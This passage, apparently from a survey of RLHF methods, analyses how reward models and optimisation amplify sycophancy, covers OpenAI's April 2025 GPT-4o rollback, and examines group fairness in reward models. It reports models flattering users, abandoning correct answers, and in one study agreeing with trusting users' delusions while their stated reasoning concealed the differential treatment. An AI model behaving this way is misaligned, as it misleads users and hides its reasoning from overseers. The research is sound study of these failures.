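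| β | Agreement with one score per group | Agreement when 1 correction in 100 scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 97% | under 0.01% |

With β = 0.1, each excellent correction has a weight of about 22,000, compared with 7.4 for an agreeing answer, so the best policy produces almost only excellent corrections. An actual training run would first have to sample these corrections often enough to reinforce them.

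Strong optimisation can increase sycophancy even when corrections score higher on average than agreeing answers. This can happen if one agreeing answer in a hundred is unusually charming, because optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers. A developer who compares only the average scores would miss the problem.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Raters' preference for agreement usually varies from pair to pair. To summarise it, Shapira and colleagues take all the pairs in which one response agrees and the other corrects, and average the log-odds of the raters' choices:

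B = average of ln(P/(1 − P))

where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, B equals the average reward gap. A positive B therefore means that weak optimisation will increase agreement.

B can be negative even if agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% repeat a dangerous error and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09. Even so, training would reduce agreement only if β were above about 10, which is extremely weak optimisation. With β = 0.1, the policy would drop the dangerous answers, keep the other agreeing ones, and go from 40% agreement to 97%. B is a good guide to whether training will raise or lower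 agreement only while the policy stays very close to where it started.

A real reward model also makes errors. If ε is its average error in predicting raters' preferences on these pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then the average reward gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With B = 0.20 and δ = 0.1, this guarantees a positive gap only if ε is below 0.018. The gap can still be positive when ε is larger, but this bound doesn't prove it.

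B measures bias towards the user, whichever side of a dispute the user takes. B can be positive both for a user who overstates a risk and for one who denies it, so balancing a dataset between the two sides would not remove the bias.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that raters who wrote the prompt themselves are the most likely to share the user's mistake, and that their labels therefore produce more sycophantic policies than labels from independent raters.

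### How often do reward models favour agreement?

The experiments added a user's mistaken guess or objection to questions from datasets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128.

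On roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreeing responses had a higher average score than corrective ones. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested one. A policy trained against these reward models would therefore be rewarded for misleading users on about a third of prompts.

To test whether the reward gap predicts behaviour, the researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n sampling on responses from a different language model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The same reward model measured the gap and chose the responses, so this mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. It gives little evidence of how well the size of the gap predicts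 the size of the change. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from, but comparing one pair of models can't show that a reward gap was the cause.

The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. For the agreeing responses, the researchers instructed the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which probably made those responses more assertive, and they did not control for length or tone. Also, not every prompt contains a real mistake; in one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

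### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

A is 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty applies only to prompts in which the user is wrong. The smallest penalty that prevents agreement from growing is

λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if that is negative. In the 55/45 example it equals 0.20, the whole reward gap, whatever the value of β. The best policy then agrees 40% of the time, exactly as often as the starting policy. The penalty stops training from making sycophancy worse but does nothing about sycophancy that was already there. Of all the policies that agree no more than the starting policy, the penalised one is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum, so in that sense it gives up as little as possible of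 what RLHF taught.

To apply the penalty, a developer has to know whether the user's belief is false, because penalizing agreement with a correct belief would punish the policy for being right. The developer also needs a way to detect agreement, such as a judge model or a small classifier run on the policy's internal activity, and estimates of m₁ and m₀. Estimating m₁ and m₀ for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single λ for all prompts, which keeps average agreement steady but lets it rise on some prompts and fall on others.

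The penalty's weak point is its detector, because a response can endorse a belief through selective framing without saying that the user is right. A policy trained with the penalty may learn the kind of endorsement that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one would.

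### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model dates from 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

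OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The votes come from the same people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to favour agreement most.

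OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The amplification theorem shows how this could happen without any signal being very biased. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores corrections 0.10 higher than agreement, the votes score agreement 0.30 higher than corrections, β = 0.05, and the starting policy agrees 40% of the time. With all the weight on the primary signal, the best policy agrees 8% of the time. With 30% of the weight on the votes, the combined gap is −0.07 + 0.09 = 0.02 in favour of agreement, and the best policy agrees 50% of the time.

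Before the launch, OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for deployment measured it. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so this one could easily have had the same bias as the new reward signal.

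OpenAI is less certain about the cause than about the events. It knows what it changed, what it tested, and that the behaviour appeared with the update. But the rollback removed every change at once, so it can't show which was responsible. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account that came out first, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model became disingenuous as a result. The longer account is more tentative, giving an "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part" and saying that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also says that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that OpenAI has no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account includes measurements of the separate changes.

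OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and let problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty block a launch even when user metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, offer some updates to volunteers first, and collect feedback that reflects users' long-term satisfaction.

### Where do measurements stand in 2026?

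A Stanford team repeated tests of 50 well-known model behaviours on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, but three, including sycophancy, had grown stronger, according to Губайловский's Russian article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (November 2026).

Cheng (2026) found that models giving advice on personal matters affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. For example, if people affirmed 40% of the actions, the models would affirm about 60%. After discussing a real conflict with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right and more eager to use the model again, which helps explain why user feedback rewards the behaviour. In another test, *ELEPHANT*, researchers presented moral conflicts from each side, and in 48% of cases the models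 told both parties that they were not in the wrong.

Such results don't show how much of the behaviour comes from preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from pretraining to release. After pretraining alone, a claim in the prompt already influenced the models, and it had more influence if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, while every later version gave them up more often.

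This second behaviour had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then made it worse in the OLMo 2 model family and reduced it in the Tülu 3 family. Both results are consistent with the theorem, since the direction of the change depends on whether the reward favours giving in.

The most common measure, the share of answers a model changes in response to a user's claim, can also mislead. Yao and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred its own answer (its lead) and how much the user's claim reduced that lead (the push), both in log-odds. The answer changes only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If training raises a model's lead from 1 to 4 and the push from 1.5 to 2.5, the model stops changing its answer even though the user's claim now influences it more. Post-training increased the lead by a factor of two to twenty, so released models can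 look more resistant than they are. On questions they could answer correctly, released models adopted a user's wrong answer 12–52% of the time when the user suggested it before they replied, and 61–100% of the time when the user suggested it afterwards.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 model lineages from early pretraining to the released model, using 741 checkpoints. They found that models usually yielded to pushback even before post-training. Huang and Cai used moral questions and wrote the model's first verdict for it, while Yao and colleagues challenged correct answers that the model had chosen itself. A model may well abandon a verdict more readily if it never favoured it, which could explain why the two studies disagree. Between the pretrained and released models, the rate of yielding to an opposing opinion typically changed by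 11 percentage points, rising in some lineages and falling in others. Models trained from the same pretrained base often yielded on different questions, so a developer can't assume that a test of one model covers the others.

Preference training can increase sycophancy even when nobody has preferred an agreeable answer. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. In half of the main data, the preferred response always came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, on the assumption that the large model writes better. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user's objection. Of the roughly 260,000 comparisons, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed sycophancy. Even so, OLMo 3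 went from abandoning correct answers under pressure 12% of the time to 32%.

To check the cause, Blank and colleagues trained the model only on the pairs that matched a large model's response with a small model's, and the rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels to prefer the small model's responses, the rate was 0.6%. The difference between the two source models had apparently left a faint trace in ordinary answers. Filtering out up to 60,000 examples had little effect.

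The increase from 12% to 32% multiplies the odds of giving in by about 3.5. In the simple two-score example with β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.12 would be enough to cause that increase. This gap corresponds to raters choosing the agreeable answer 53% of the time. A developer who inspected individual comparisons would be unlikely to notice a preference that weak.

An average over all users can also hide sycophancy that affects only some of them. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with delusional ideas only when the user's history suggested that they trusted AI. With sceptical users, they rewarded sensible answers. The model learned to agree with the trusting users, and its written reasoning rarely mentioned why it treated the two groups differently. A test that used only sceptical users would have missed the problem.

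## Whose preferences does the reward model end up encoding?

A reward model's average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a small group. Suppose a model predicts choices with 75% accuracy for nine-tenths of people and 55% accuracy for the rest. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 55% = 73%. Its predictions for the smaller group are little better than chance, but raising that group's accuracy to 75% would increase the average by only two percentage points.

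Per-group measurement means reporting each group's result separately. The groups can be raters, users, or people the text describes, and each kind of group calls for a different comparison.

| Groups of | What to compare | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | How often the reward model agrees with each group's choices | It matches younger raters' choices more often than older raters' |
| Users | How well it judges responses to each group's prompts | It makes more mistakes when the question is in a dialect |
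| People described in the text | Which version it prefers when only the group changes | It prefers a nurse to be "she" and an engineer to be "he" |

Good results in one row don't guarantee good results in another. If male and female raters both prefer responses that stereotype nurses, a reward model can match both groups' preferences equally well and still reproduce the stereotype.

### How many labels does a group need?

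To compare an accuracy of p₁ in one group with p₂ in another, a developer needs roughly this many labels from each:

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Distinguishing 75% from 65% takes about 325 labels per group, and 75% from 70% about 1,250. The formula assumes independent labels, so if ten people supply all 325 for a group, the result describes those ten better than it describes the group.

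Groups also overlap, so a reward model may do well for women and for older people on average but badly for older women. Two genders, five age bands and six ethnic groups make 60 combinations, which would need 19,500 labels at 325 each. Existing datasets fall far short of this. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) used one dataset with 17,172 raters in 2,535 demographic combinations, or about seven people each, and another with 123 raters in 48 combinations, or fewer than three each.

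Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Sixty tests at the 5% level will flag three groups on average even if no group differs. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the requirement from 325 labels per group to about 725. Holm's method gives the same protection and loses slightly less power. It tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/60, the next against 0.05/59 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it reports. It suits a first screening if the developer then checks the flagged groups on new labels.

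If no difference shows up for a small group, the group may have too few labels to reveal one. With 50 labels and a measured accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is 12 points either way, so developers should publish that margin along with the accuracy.

### Whose survey answers do reward models favour?

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the opinions of different groups. The main test used 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and the answers of 60 demographic groups. The reward model scored every answer option c to a question q, and Elle turned the scores into shares:

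P(c | q) = e^(r(q, c)) / Σ e^(r(q, c′))

The sum runs over all the options. Alignment with a group is then the average over all questions of

1 − D/D_max

where D is the distance between the reward model's shares and the group's, and D_max is the largest distance possible. For options with a natural order, such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", D counts how much of the total has to move, and how many steps, to turn one set of shares into the other.

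These figures depend on the scale of the rewards. Suppose 20% of a group disagree with a statement, 30% are neutral and 50% agree.

| Scores for disagree, neutral, agree | Shares | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 9%, 24%, 67% | 0.86 |
| 0, 3, 6 | 0.2%, 5%, 95% | 0.68 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.85 |

The second reward model has the same preferences as the first, but its scores are on a scale three times as large and its alignment is much lower. The third has no preferences, yet its alignment is almost as high as the first's. In Elle's results, alignment with all PRISM participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models. Much of that range could come from differences in the scale of their scores.

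Elle therefore put more weight on how the groups ranked, from best to worst aligned with each reward model. The rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. Agreement was strongest on income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and weak on ethnicity (0.30) and US citizenship (0.05). The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked near the bottom.

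Reward models can rank groups similarly without sharing opinions. A model that gives nearly equal shares to every option will be closest to the groups whose members are most divided, whatever they are divided about, so several such models would rank the groups alike. This could explain the low ranking of people with extreme views just as well as a shared bias could. Adding a dummy model that scores all options equally would help to separate the two explanations.

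Elle also tried to steer the reward models by adding a demographic description to the prompt in three formats. The effects were tiny, and most models matched the target group better without the description. Two of five models became more likely to reward stereotypes after steering, and one became less likely. So the experiment gives no evidence that prompting removes the bias. The seven models date from 2023 or earlier, and Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so the particular rankings may not hold for current reward models.

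Using judge models as raters doesn't avoid the problem. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) had four small language models label posts for hate speech, violence and similar content. When the models chose labels that no human rater had chosen, the larger models were more confident in them than the smaller ones. All four models also diverged more from some demographic groups of raters than from others.

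### Stereotypes that cancel in the average

Counting which of two texts a reward model prefers avoids the problem of scale. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) did this for 27 models, including some DPO policies scored by their implicit rewards. One test, StereoSet, provides a short context with two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The bias score is the log-odds of choosing the second, so a negative score means a preference for stereotypes. These are the results for Skywork-8B, a widely downloaded reward model:

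| Stereotypes about | Pairs | Log-odds | Chose the anti-stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

The overall score looks neutral only because opposing preferences cancel out. The religion figure has a margin of error of about 11 points because it is based on only 78 pairs. Of the 16 purpose-built reward models in the pool, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the opposite. On race, they split seven to seven.

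A developer would learn more about a reward model's stereotypes from knowing its base model than from its benchmark score. Across the 24 models with published scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, those with higher scores tended to avoid race stereotypes more (a rank correlation of 0.56) but not gender stereotypes (−0.37). The negative figure could be chance, and it mostly reflects a difference between DPO policies, which were close to neutral, and dedicated reward models, which preferred gender stereotypes whatever their score. The correlation for race disappeared among models built on the same family of base models.

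Two tests of the same bias can also disagree. ArmoRM-8B scored the gender stereotype higher in about two-thirds of StereoSet pairs. On WinoGender, which swaps "he" and "she" in sentences about people at work, it scored each pronoun higher about half the time. But a model that always scored "she" higher for nurses and "he" higher for engineers could also produce an even split, so the overall split can miss stereotypes entirely. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also calculated scores for each occupation, which can reveal such stereotypes.

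Avoiding stereotypes can make a model's choices less relevant. Given a stereotypical continuation and an irrelevant sentence, four of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely chose the continuation in 87–95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B, which had the strongest overall preference against stereotypes, chose the irrelevant sentence in 56%. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, it chose the irrelevant sentence in about 13%, and its preference against stereotypes reversed. An audit should therefore use the same prompt format as the training run.

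### Do reward models judge dialect fairly?

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. It used 1,843 RewardBench examples, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and converted all three texts with rules that speakers of the variety had checked. Each reward model then chose between the two responses, once in the original version and once in the converted one. Every model was less accurate on the converted texts, by 4 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models after Holm's correction.

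One prompt was a request for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. A reward model correctly scored the refusal higher in the standard version, but it scored a response that gave the PIN higher when the question was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Using the same examples in both versions reduces the number needed, because only examples on which the verdict changes affect the measured difference. Suppose a model is right only in the standard version on 8% of examples and right only in the dialect version on 4%. Detecting this 4-point gap takes about 590 paired examples. With a separate set of examples for each version, and accuracies of 80% and 76%, it would take about 1,700 examples per set.

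The main doubt is that the reward models may have reacted partly to odd spelling, because linguistics students who spoke the variety rated texts converted by the pronunciation rules as only moderately natural, at 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs of texts with genuine dialect, nine models scored the dialect version higher, six scored the standard version higher, and two showed no clear difference. These texts had no prompts and came mostly from social media, so they don't closely resemble a chatbot's responses. Neither test establishes how reward models treat real users who write in dialect.

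When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models also preferred a reply in standard English. That isn't necessarily a fault, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used standard English more trustworthy than one that used their own variety. Those users should decide whether a reward model encourages replies in their dialect.

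A newer audit, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), found a less consistent pattern. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer after a question in standard English and after the same question in dialect. They scored the answer higher after the standard question on algorithm problems, but higher after the dialect question on logic and planning problems. All the differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

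But this comparison has a weakness that Mire's accuracy test avoids. Only reward gaps between responses to the same prompt matter, so a reward model can add five points to every response to one prompt alone without changing its predictions or the best policy. A lower score for the same answer after a dialect question therefore doesn't show that training would harm dialect users. The effect on those users depends on whether the reward model still ranks good answers above bad ones for them, and by how much.

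The objection is even more serious for a benchmark of group fairness in reward models. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 research papers from each of eight disciplines, such as physics and economics. They used eight reward models to score each paper's abstract as a response to a request to write one for its title. They treated the disciplines as occupational groups and expected a fair reward model to give all eight the same average score. No model did, and at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines differed significantly under every model.

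Each abstract answers a different prompt, so average scores can't be compared directly across disciplines. Economics abstracts could score lower than physics abstracts even if the reward model judged economists' questions perfectly. With 16,000 abstracts, even small differences become statistically significant. Based on the published test statistics, discipline accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores under one model and 18% under another.

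Song and colleagues also divide the largest gap between disciplines by the average score, which gives results from 10% to 263%, and −112% for one model. Suppose the highest group averages 1.2, the lowest averages 0.8 and the overall average is 1, so the gap is 40%. Adding 9 to every reward leaves the reward model's preferences unchanged but reduces the gap to 4%. These percentages therefore can't support the paper's conclusion that the best reward models are also the fairest.

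### What the base model contributes

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on rather than from the people who labelled its data, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten leading reward models score one-word answers to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

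These reward models came from different developers, so the training data could have caused the difference. To test this, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In another series, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after the same number of comparisons.

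The gap was also large in two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But their training method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its preferences. The base models already showed the same pattern. Llama gave higher probabilities to the achievement words and Gemma to the relationship words.

One-word answers are very different from ordinary conversation, and a preference for "love" over "freedom" may make little difference to practical advice. But inheritance from the base model could explain why base-model family predicted avoidance of race stereotypes better than benchmark scores did. It also means that recruiting more representative raters may not be enough if the developer has too few comparisons to override the inherited preferences. If an audit finds a gap, an ablation is needed to determine whether the raters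 or the base model caused it.

### Can a model learn how each group judges?

If groups judge differently, one remedy is to predict each group's ratings instead of the average. Xu's team built a model containing several small networks, called experts. For each rating, the model selects two or three experts based on the text, the rater and the rater's demographic traits. For every demographic group, the model predicted toxicity ratings, on which raters disagreed a lot, more accurately than five alternatives. On chatbot safety, where demographic traits explained little, it did worse than a simpler model.

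The model also learned about raters as individuals. Some of its success may come from recognising them, because in four of the five datasets at least 85% of the raters were in both the training and the test data. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, separated the effect of demographic traits from that of individual identity. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people on tasks such as judging politeness and offensiveness. Adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions for raters in the training data, but adding an ID number for each rater improved them much more. With the ID included, the demographic traits added almost nothing.

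The traits barely helped with raters the model had not seen before. Most of the earlier improvement came from raters whose combination of traits was unique, which let the model identify them individually. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) had already warned against inferring a rater's views from the average of their group, an error known as the ecological fallacy.

Measuring groups separately can still be useful when group membership doesn't help predict individual ratings. Suppose half the raters are women, and 60% of women and 50% of men find a comment offensive. Guessing "offensive" for every rater will be right 55% of the time. Knowing a rater's gender doesn't improve that figure, because "offensive" is still the best guess for a woman and either guess about a man is right half the time. Yet the ten-point gap can matter to a developer deciding what the assistant may write.

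Prompting a judge model to imitate a group takes fewer resources than training it to do so, but is less reliable. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) gave five open models every combination of raters' traits on five tasks. The models' agreement with people usually peaked at three traits or fewer and fell when the prompt included every trait. On toxicity, the best combination raised one model's agreement from 0.276 to 0.323, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On politeness, adding race to the prompt lowered another model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

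The peaks probably look better than they are. Eight traits make 28 possible pairs but only one full set, and the best of 28 results will usually beat a single result even if all combinations are equally good. A developer who chose a combination this way would need to confirm it on new ratings.

### Training for the worst-off group

Another remedy is to maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group instead of the average. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves that maximising the average can sacrifice a small group. Suppose policy A gives 90% of people a satisfaction of 80 and the other 10% a satisfaction of 50, while policy B gives them 70 and 60. The average is 77 under A and 69 under B, so ordinary training selects A. A worst-group objective selects B because the lowest group satisfaction is 60 under B and 50 under A. In general, if moving from B to A raises the majority's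 satisfaction by Δ and lowers that of a minority of share ε by the same amount, the average rises by (1 − 2ε)Δ, which is positive whenever the minority is smaller than half. In this example, choosing B over A lowers average satisfaction by 0.8 × 10 = 8 points.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes the same problem as a flaw in the procedure, because the averaged objective puts minority preferences at a disadvantage before policy training begins. Its experiments used controlled data and predefined groups, so they don't show how large the effect is in a commercial assistant.

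MaxMin-RLHF, the best-known method of this kind, fits a separate reward model for each group and trains the policy to raise the lowest of the groups' rewards. It works less well for the small groups it is meant to protect. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that the minority's scores got worse as its share of the data shrank, because its reward model had less data to learn from. If a group makes up 2% of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model has only 200. SharedRep-RLHF learns a common set of features from all the groups' data, so each group's own data only has to determine how that group weighs them.

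Separate reward models also have separate zero points, so which group has the lowest reward can depend on where those points are arbitrarily set. A developer can set each group's zero at its average reward for the starting policy, then compare how much each group has gained from training.

Group-robust DPO works with losses instead of rewards. The survey *RLHF* (2025) gives its objective, which in simplified notation is

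minimise over policies: the largest value of Σ w_g · L_g, over all weights w_g that sum to 1, plus a KL penalty

L_g is the average DPO loss on group g's comparisons. During training, the method shifts weight towards groups with a high loss. But a high loss can also mean that a group's members disagree with each other. If they split 50/50 on every pair, no policy can bring their loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while a group that splits 90/10 can reach 0.33. The method may then concentrate weight on a group whose loss it can't reduce. Measuring each group's loss relative to the lowest that group could reach would avoid this, but estimating that minimum takes several labels per pair.

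All these methods depend on knowing who belongs to which group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that real preferences may not form stable groups, and that membership can be ambiguous or confidential. It proposes using a set of reward functions that matches the split among raters on each pair of responses. If 30% of raters prefer response A, about 30% of the functions should score A higher. The developer doesn't need to know anyone's age or race, but still has to decide how to train one policy from conflicting reward functions.

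### A reward for each person

Personalised reward models skip groups altogether. A common design scores every response on a few features that all users share and gives each user u their own weights:

r_u(x, y) = Σ w_{u,k} · φ_k(x, y)

In the example of the user who had lost their job, a single reward model could only score the three responses equally. With one feature each for information, comfort and practical steps, three sets of weights would represent all three groups of raters exactly. The developer learns the features φ_k from everyone's comparisons, then fits only the weights for each new user. According to *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), a few dozen ranked pairs are enough to fit these weights by logistic regression.

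Even a few dozen pairs is a lot to ask of a user, and research datasets contain roughly that many per user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) found 1,287 people in PRISM with enough data to use, averaging six conversations each. *LoRe* (2025), which uses the weighted design, found that two rival methods that summarise each user as a hidden code hardly improved with more examples. The method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) needs different users to rate the same prompts, which the original PRISM data don't provide.

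Making a reward model larger does not make up for a lack of information about the user. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a conventionally fine-tuned reward model predicted individual choices in PRISM with 63.3% accuracy at 8 billion parameters and 63.4% at 70 billion. Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to remove, because PRISM's participants sometimes gave very different scores to identical responses.

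Much of the evidence for personalisation comes from simulated users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tested its method on three widely used benchmarks, with reward models of only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. One of the benchmarks, PersonalLLM, simulates each user as a combination of existing reward models. The weighted design assumes a similar structure, so it should do better on these users than on real people, whose preferences may not fit that structure as well.

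Personal rewards don't by themselves determine what a shared assistant should do. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes using them as members of a jury. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that developers have not yet applied such pluralistic methods to widely available models, and argues that there is a limit to how pluralistic a single model can be.

Giving every user their own reward can also increase sycophancy. If a user consistently prefers to hear that they are right, their weights will reward sycophancy more strongly than a shared reward model would. A developer could limit this by personalising only features such as length, tone and level of detail, and keeping the same weight on accuracy for everyone.

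## How can an ablation show which component caused an effect?

Suppose a developer replaces the rule "minimise harm" with a more specific one, retrains the assistant, and finds that it refuses fewer requests for accurate bad reviews, like the one of the builder. Changing the wording also changed the judge model's labels, the reward model trained on them, and the responses of the policy trained against that reward model. The new reward model may also be more accurate on the new policy's responses than the old one was on the old policy's, so some of the improvement could come from reduced drift. If the developer hired different raters in the meantime, the raters' leanings changed too. A before-and-after comparison measures only the combined effect of these causes, which is why nobody could tell from OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o which change had made the model sycophantic.

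An ablation changes one component and holds the rest fixed. But if the components can influence each other, the developer has to train with every combination of them.

### Eight runs for three components

A Constitutional AI pipeline might use one written principle for harmlessness and human raters for helpfulness. An ablation could vary three parts of this pipeline. The principle has either its old or its new wording, the raters are either the current contractors or a representative sample of users, and the reward model is either frozen or refreshed halfway through training. Testing every combination takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 training runs.

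Frozen and refreshed runs need the same number of labels, because extra data was probably a large part of why iterated RLHF helped. In a frozen run, raters might label 4,000 pairs of responses from the starting policy. In a refreshed run, they would label 2,000 of those pairs at the start and 2,000 pairs of the policy's current responses halfway through. The judge model's labels would follow the same split.

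Everything else stays the same, including the prompts, the starting pairs, the judge model, β, the policy from which the KL penalty measures distance, and the number of updates. The reward model's base model should stay the same too, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma had different values even when trained on identical comparisons. The developer should also rescale every reward model's scores to have the same spread on a common set of responses. Otherwise the same β would mean stronger optimisation under reward models with more extreme scores.

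The outcomes should include how often the policy refuses harmless requests, how often it agrees with false beliefs, and how far the reward model's predicted win rate exceeds the actual one. Raters from neither pool make the judgments, and the developer reports each outcome separately for each group of users and raters. It also helps to record how many labels the new wording changed and how accurate each reward model was, because these figures show the stage at which an effect first appears.

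### Reading the results

Here are invented results for one outcome, the percentage of requests for accurate bad reviews that the policy refuses:

| Wording | Raters | Frozen reward model | Refreshed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Contractors | 40 | 24 |
| Old | Representative | 36 | 20 |
| New | Contractors | 20 | 16 |
| New | Representative | 16 | 12 |

A component's main effect is its average effect across all settings of the other two. With either group of raters, the new wording lowers refusals by 20 points if the reward model is frozen and by 8 if it is refreshed, so its main effect is −14 points. Refreshing the reward model has a main effect of −10 points, and using the representative raters has a main effect of −4.

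An interaction means that one component's effect depends on another's setting. Averaged over the two groups of raters, refreshing lowers refusals from 38% to 22% under the old wording, but only from 18% to 14% under the new one:

interaction = (14 − 18) − (22 − 38) = 12 points

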